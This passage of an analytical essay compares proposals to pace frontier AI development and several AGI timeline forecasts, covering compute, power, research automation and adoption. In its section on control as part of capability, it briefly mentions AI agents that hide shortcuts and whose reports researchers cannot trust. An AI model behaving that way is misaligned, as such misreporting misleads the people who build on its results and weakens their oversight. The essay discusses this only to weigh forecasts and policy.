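| Pachocki | Base models with a loss below the limit | RL and research on algorithms | At most halves the pace, if Ivanov's figures hold for closed models |
| Amodei | Use of a new frontier model for capability research | Research with older models | 126 days' delay for a 60-day wait |
| Larsen and Dean | Capability research beyond 15% of compute | Customer service and safety research | About a year's delay |

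People at the AI Futures Project built the model behind one of the last two estimates and made the other. Both estimates depend heavily on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will improve itself, so they are more useful for comparing the proposals than for predicting dates.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait Anthropic offers is absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the critical level once self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, that would add only 84 days.

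### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics object to who proposed the plan. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping their industry's rules to suit themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic, though Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay.

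In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the November plan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest investors expected the plan to cost Anthropic much.

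The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a start-up a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic. The waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the strongest unreleased model, which may well be Anthropic. Whatever Amodei's motives, they don't affect whether people can monitor the next generation of models, but they are a good reason to have someone else write the rules and judge compliance.

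### Limits on permission

So far, weak oversight has not stopped capability from rising. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index in June 2026, and the company's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November. Monitoring problems came to light throughout those months. Better oversight might have made the rise faster, since researchers spend time on review and RL needs reliable scoring.

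Oversight has limited companies' permission to scale rather than their ability to. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as The Rupture Brief reports. Anthropic's six-week delay is another example. Both companies still had their chips and researchers, and either could have resumed whenever it chose.

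If only one of three equally strong laboratories adopts a voluntary limit, the frontier will advance almost as fast as before. That is why Pachocki wants common limits and Amodei wants a law. thezvi quotes Altman linking the idea to the White House Accord, in which the laboratories agreed to establish shared safety standards. As of early December, nobody had agreed on a limit for loss or a milestone for crossing it.

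If limits did constrain companies, the difference between permission and capability would partly disappear. Pachocki's rule would prevent a company from training the stronger base model, so nobody would have its abilities. Amodei's rule restricts the use of an existing model, but because each model helps to build the next, the restriction also delays the abilities of later models.

### Control as part of capability

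Some people think oversight and capability don't compete. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". On this view, an agent that people can't control isn't very capable, because nobody can let it do much.

Control could be the main limit on useful autonomy even without a regulator. Suppose an agent does a job worth $100 to an employer, but in one case out of 200 it causes $30,000 of damage. The damage averages $150 a job, so the employer would lose money by using the agent, even though 99.5% of jobs go well. Doing the work twice as fast wouldn't help much, because the accidents would continue. If better control cut them to one in 1,000 jobs, the average damage would fall to $30, and the employer would gain an average of $70 a job.

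The argument is strongest when people define general AI by the work it can do, because behaving as users intend is then part of a model's ability. A clever researcher who hides shortcuts is still bad at research, because colleagues will build on false results. Anthropic's audit scores, if they hold up, suggest that stronger pretraining may even make models more likely to behave as intended.

People's ability to oversee a model can get worse while the model's behaviour gets better. The same gains in pretraining that may make a model more trustworthy also let it do more without written reasoning, which makes its trustworthiness harder to confirm. An employer who doesn't know the accident rate needs about 3,000 jobs in a row without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and also needs a way to notice any accident that happens.

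## Four forecasts that assume different bottlenecks

An employer who wants an agent to complete thousands of tasks without an accident before trusting it will adopt it slowly. Forecasters who think general AI depends on such employers will therefore predict a late date, while those who think it depends on research inside the laboratories can mostly ignore this delay. In 2026, serious forecasts ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century.

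### Epoch AI on electricity and chips

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that would be technically possible by 2030. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. The report concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which had exceeded GPT-2 by a similar factor. The forecast is about the size of a training run, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for one that large.

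| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI estimated the power needed by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, which need about 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 MW in all. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200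 times Meta's 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW.

Epoch AI expected US data centre capacity to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of the 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 GW, spread over several sites.

Communication delay limits training because each training step has to finish before the next begins. If a run needs ten million steps in nine months, each step can take at most 2.4 seconds, however many chips the company owns. Developers can process more text per step and take fewer steps, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text helps less and less.

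Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. Neither would be a hard limit, since a company that planned three to five years ahead could pay for new gas or solar plants. The equipment to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips.

### The build-out of 2026

Epoch AI's main condition was that developers would invest hundreds of billions of dollars, and they have. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion, up from the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for the four companies in 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030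 would cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power.

Chip supply also looks adequate. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's total. If those shipments grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from that level, they alone would add up to about 185 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2029. Epoch AI's central estimate for one training run was 100 million.

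Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the fourfold annual growth in the computing power used for training runs that the 2024 study started from. Longer runs can make up some of the difference. But even if runs get 20% longer each year, as they had been, a developer on the fourfold trend would need to triple its share of the world's new chips in four years.

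The leading models haven't followed that trend. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 gives about 3 × 10²⁷ by late 2026, but most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶. Other companies may have done much larger, undisclosed runs. Still, Anthropic advanced the frontier with about a thirtieth of the compute on the trend line, so a lack of power or chips for a single run is unlikely to have held it back. A shortage would first affect experiments, reinforcement learning and service to customers, which all use the same chips.

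Money may run short before electricity does. Spending by the four companies grew about 80% in a year, and four more years of growth at that rate would bring it to nearly $8 trillion, around a quarter of the current annual output of the United States. The companies already depend on lenders. Reuters (2026) reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and The Next Web reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Companies that borrow to build may have to stop when lenders lose confidence, while those that build from profits can continue through a bad year for AI shares.

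Local opposition affects where companies can build. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) relays CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November. The results make it harder to find a site for a single 5 GW campus, which the head of the utility NextEra had already told an interviewer would be challenging. The obvious response is to build smaller sites in friendlier places, and Epoch AI thought the links between them could carry enough data to train one model across them.

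Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up from 2025, still found that the trends could continue. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automated research as the most credible things that could change the pace. *Slowdown After 2028* argues instead that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that natural text will run out at about the same time. Matching the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

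Epoch AI's forecast would be less credible if a developer with the money started in time but still couldn't get the power or chips for such a training run by 2030. If investors stopped paying, or nobody wanted a run that large, the forecast could still be right about what was feasible.

### The AI Futures Project on automated research

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the main bottleneck is a shortage of research labour, which AI will soon end. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. They later replaced the model behind it with the one described in their *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had.

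In the new model, progress comes from training compute and research, which takes both human and AI labour. AI first speeds up coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. AI also improves at what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Once AI has both skills, progress no longer depends on human researchers, and each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

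In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a simple way to date the Automated Coder. Call the speed-up that AI gives to a company's programmers $U$, so that $U = 1$ means no help at all. If $U - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the current speed-up at 2, the speed-up at the milestone at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

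The result depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up work, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a current speed-up of 4 and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kokotajlo derived from the surveys, the Automated Coder arrives around June 2027. With a speed-up of 1.04 and a doubling time of 5 months, it arrives in the spring of 2030.

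The forecasters also tried two other methods, based on METR's time horizons and on the revenue of the leading AI company, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo found this agreement somewhat reassuring. I find it less so, because the same few people guessed the parameters for all three methods and already had rough views about the dates.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR later reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

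They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, will arrive before 2028. TED-AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They got their dates for the AI researcher in several ways:

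| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

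The earliest date comes from an unusual case in the model. When a measurement is noisy and the model gave the result a very low probability, the measurement may just be too high. Suppose 4 of 100 simulated futures have a true speed-up of 1.7 and the other 96 have 1.3, and that METR would report a doubling in 80% of the fast futures but also in 20% of the slow ones. It would then report about three correct doublings and 19 false ones, so the chance that the speed-up was real would be only 14%. The model may instead have given fast futures too low a probability. Lifland and colleagues lean toward this explanation and look for the mistake, but couldn't firmly identify it. They get a later date than February when they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

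In August, Lifland's main worry about what could slow progress, apart from mistakes in the model, was that synthetic data might not fully replace real data. Brendan Halstead thought that "epistemics and alignment" might become the bottleneck. If researchers can't trust what an agent reports, its technical skill stops adding much. He also allowed for sequential steps that a simple model leaves out. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expected training compute and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which would offset some of the gains from automation.

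Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of the evidence on AI research but disputes the last step, from AI research to other fields. People with long timelines usually think that an AI that is superb at AI research would still need data from medicine, law or management to beat the experts there, and that collecting it takes time. METR's report covers AI research at one company and doesn't address this point. His objection seems right to me, but it doesn't count against the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives that forecast a somewhat under 50% chance of coming true, though he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher had arrived by the end of 2028.

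If the speed-up stopped growing, that would count against the forecasters' model. If AI were still making Anthropic's progress only 1.7 times as fast in late 2027, after another year of better AI systems, the feedback would be much weaker than the forecasters assume.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to reach their milestone, the transformation of the economy and society. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

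Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between developing new methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Once a better model exists, someone still has to make it reliable enough for a particular job, work out who is responsible for its mistakes, and reorganise the job around it. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they rearranged the whole factory, which took a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control, and more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

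In this view capability isn't the bottleneck, so news about capability matters less than people think. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had accepted their thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive GPT-6 wouldn't refute it. This is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test with the capability news that arrives every month.

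In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, which he says people should take seriously. The AI Futures Project forecasts such a discontinuity for 2027, so the two disagree more about whether it will happen than about what it would mean for research. Narayanan did not apply this exception to his second claim, that no milestone companies reach in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he does expect the jobs of the future to be radically different.

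The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Programmers adopted AI very quickly. The AI Futures Project reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. But software is probably the easiest place to start, because programmers can adapt the tool themselves and test its work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) cites both a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and the fact that AI still struggles to run a business. Running a business well requires reliability over months, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is scarce.

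Revenue would be a fair test. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's revenue is growing five to seven times a year. Sixfold annual growth from about $10 billion in early 2026 would take it past $2 trillion in early 2029, and I don't see how that fits with adoption taking decades. If revenue stalled at around $200 billion while models kept improving, Narayanan and Kapoor would look right. A rapid loss of office jobs soon after the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher would count against the claim he made without allowing any exceptions.

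### The panel's 2050 and 2047

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with very good records at predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI, and it published the answers in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that

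- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked when more than half the panelists would agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance that it would happen by 2065.

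People who quote "2050" usually leave out the assumption. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 at all. Multiplying the two suggests a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039, with even odds only around 2057. (Medians from two questions don't strictly combine this way, but the error should be small compared with the range.)

The word "every" makes the standard very demanding. If there were 400 non-physical occupations and a system beat the 90th percentile in 396 of them, it wouldn't meet the standard, even if the other four employed hardly anyone. The date therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level, where data may be scarce or good work hard to recognise. A forecaster could expect AI to do nearly all office work by 2035 and still predict that it won't meet the standard until 2050.

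The published summary gives no reasons for the dates, although the institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The panelists don't share a single model, so they have no agreed bottleneck. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that panelists in an earlier round often gave similar numbers for very different reasons. Some thought the data-centre boom was a bubble, while others thought better agents would let companies raise their revenue dramatically without hiring. The median of such forecasts summarizes opinions and can't be broken down into steps as a calculation can.

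The panel can still be wrong, and one of its nearer-term forecasts soon looked too slow. Asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's tests by the end of 2026, experts gave a median of 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The experts' median year for reaching eight hours was 2030, but at METR's latest doubling time, a model would reach it about five months after the May result.

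The panel now expects slightly larger effects from AI than it did before. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel's dates would be badly off if AI came to outperform good professionals in every office job by the early 2030s, but would look sensible if AI still fell short in some large occupation in 2040.

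### How much of the gap is a matter of definition

Mowshowitz complains that people use the word "timelines" for at least six different things, from the first system with some ability to the point at which human decisions no longer matter. The three definitions that sound most alike differ in several ways:

| | Superhuman AI researcher | TED-AI | The panel's AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has to beat | The best human researchers | Top experts | 90th-percentile professionals |
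| Range of work | AI research | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 90% of tasks in every non-physical job |
| Further requirements | None | None | On sale, cost limit, most panelists agree |
| Condition | No deliberate slowdown | No deliberate slowdown | Agreement comes before 2100 |
| Forecast | Likely in 2027 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Some of the forecasts disagree little once it is clear which milestone each one predicts. Epoch AI could be right that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is feasible by 2030, and Narayanan and Kapoor could also be right that hospitals will take another 20 years to reorganise around the resulting model.

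Definitions and delays explain about four of the 23 years, from 2027 to 2050, that separate the AI Futures Project from the panel. If TED-AI arrived at the start of 2028, it would beat top experts, which is a higher standard than the panel's 90th percentile. Allowing three years for a company to release it, for the cost to fall and for most panelists to be convinced, the panel's AGI would exist by 2031. The median expert said 2050, 19 years later. The panel may have allowed for war, regulation or a treaty, which the AI Futures Project excludes, but I doubt that this accounts for most of those 19 years.

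The rest has to come from beliefs about the bottleneck, and a small calculation shows how much difference these can make. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a milestone is ten years away at the old pace of progress, and change only what limits the pace from then on:

| What limits progress | Pace after 2026 | Milestone reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research labour, and AI keeps adding to it | 1.7 times the old pace, doubling every year | Spring 2029 |
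| Research labour, but the speed-up stops growing | 1.7 times the old pace | Late 2032 |
| Nothing new | The old pace | End of 2036 |
| Growth in training compute | The old pace until the end of 2028, then 3.5 times slower | End of 2056 |

The four forecasters agree on how good AI is today and how far it has to go, but their dates differ by up to 27 years. The forecast in the last row is too pessimistic because it assumes that progress depends only on compute and ignores better algorithms. Its date is close to the one the panel gave even odds, but the panelists may not have reasoned the same way.

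Events in 2026 support earlier dates for capability, and both the panel and the AI Futures Project underestimated that year's progress. But forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In February, the AI Futures Project found that the quantities it measured were advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by August it put the figure at 70% to 90%. Wiblin had been researching why people's timelines were getting longer, and the situation changed just as he was finishing. Someone who moves their date by several years after each surprise will probably have to move it back at some point.

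Nothing in 2026 tested the later steps. Nobody has yet seen whether a superhuman AI researcher can quickly learn to run a hospital, or how long a hospital would take to allow that.
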